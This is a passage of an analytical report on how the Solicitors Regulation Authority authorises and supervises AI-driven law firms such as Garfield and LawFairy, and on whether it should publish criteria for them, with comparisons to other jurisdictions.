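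The SRA has not published special criteria for AI-driven firms. A spokesperson told Thomas that the SRA had authorised LawFairy "in the same way we authorise any law firm". Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the International Bar Association's technology committee, said the SRA allows AI-led services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". Lundqvist's description fits the two firms so far, but it isn't a published rule, and Garfield's licence covers far more than debt claims.

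The SRA's warning notice of 17 August 2026, issued mainly in response to false citations and leaks of confidential information, applies to every firm. In it, the regulator says that it sets standards without prescribing how firms must meet them. New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount* put the number of reports of possible AI misuse at 42 in the year to July 2026. The SRA assessed 16,499 misconduct reports of all kinds in a recent year, so possible AI misuse accounted for roughly one in 400, although some misuse surely goes unnoticed.

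The regulator has also tried ways to help firms experiment. In April 2025 it gave solicitors at a company called Valla a two-year waiver from its rules so that they could do AI-assisted claims work, according to its *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. In June 2026 it joined the government's AI Growth Lab, which advises companies on testing AI products under the existing rules. Taking part does not amount to authorisation. According to the government's announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, one of the lab's aims is to build a clearer picture of "what good regulatory oversight of AI looks like", which suggests that the regulators aren't yet ready to write criteria.

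Supervision may become more active. Under the SRA's draft strategy for 2027 to 2030, most firms would mainly supply routine data, while riskier firms would face targeted reviews (Rose, 2026, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*). Garfield could fall into either group, because the claims it handles are small but all depend on the same software.

### Case-by-case review or published criteria?

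The best argument for reviewing each firm individually is that Garfield and LawFairy are so different. Requiring a solicitor to read every document would suit Garfield but would probably destroy LawFairy's business. Garfield's LLM might fail a rule that would suit LawFairy, such as one requiring the same facts to always produce the same output. Any rule the SRA had written in 2025 with only Garfield in mind could easily have been wrong for the next applicant.

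But applicants then have to work out for themselves what the SRA wants, and Garfield's review took eight months. Clients can't tell what minimum standard a firm has met. Consistent decisions also depend on staff who understand the technology, and the Law Gazette reported that the Legal Services Board thinks regulators are short of money and specialist expertise.

Published criteria would help with these problems if they set standards for results and let each firm choose its method. For example, the SRA could require each firm to have an independent lawyer check a random sample of its output and report the error rate. An acceptable rate would be hard to choose because nobody has good figures for human lawyers. Criteria for AI firms would also need to define "AI", and under the SRA's current definition LawFairy could argue that its most important component is exempt.

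Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate writing in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), expects the SRA to rely on existing duties and to examine firms after something has gone wrong. She predicts that it will ask why a firm chose its system and what risks it identified beforehand, and she says that checking the output is "not a primary control". The questions are sensible, but she understates the importance of checking. In its warning notice, the SRA tells solicitors to make sure that the cases they cite are genuine, which they can do only by checking.

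Publishing what the SRA has learned from Garfield would be an easier first step than writing criteria, which would be largely guesswork without such evidence. With so few firms, the SRA couldn't make the findings anonymous, and a firm might be less candid if it expected its mistakes to be made public. The SRA could reduce this risk by agreeing with the firm in advance which figures to publish, such as the share of drafts that a solicitor had to correct.

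### Other jurisdictions

Arizona has a programme that lets non-lawyers own law firms. Vajpei and Mishra describe how Eudia Counsel, an "AI-augmented law firm" with non-lawyer owners, operates under it. The firm helps corporate clients with contracts and with checks on companies they plan to buy. Taken literally, Thomas's statement in April 2026 that no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorising "AI-enabled firms" was therefore already wrong.

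The claim is more defensible if it refers to firms like Garfield, where the client normally deals with software. Eudia Counsel is closer to Conclusive Legal than to Garfield. Utah has run a test scheme since 2020 for legal businesses that its ordinary rules would forbid. Thomas mentions technology-enabled models there but does not name a firm like Garfield. No clear counterexample had emerged by December 2026.

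India bars non-lawyers from owning law firms, which rules out the model in its English form. Garfield has angel investors and a physicist as co-founder, so it would have to change its ownership to operate there as a law firm. The ban does not cover the software, so an Indian firm owned by lawyers might be able to use a similar system.

Canada and Australia had no equivalent of Garfield in June 2026. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) pointed out that in Australia a human lawyer must hold the practising certificate behind any regulated service. Garfield also depends on a solicitor with a practising certificate, so the contrast is smaller than it seems.

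England's ownership rules are already attracting interest from abroad. Lina Law, whose AI agents do most of the preparation for its lawyers, opened in Brussels in late 2026. Its co-founder, Franck-Victor Laurant, plans to apply for an English licence in 2027. He said that turning a technology company into a law firm was "much easier" in England than in Belgium (Hilborne, 2026, *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*).
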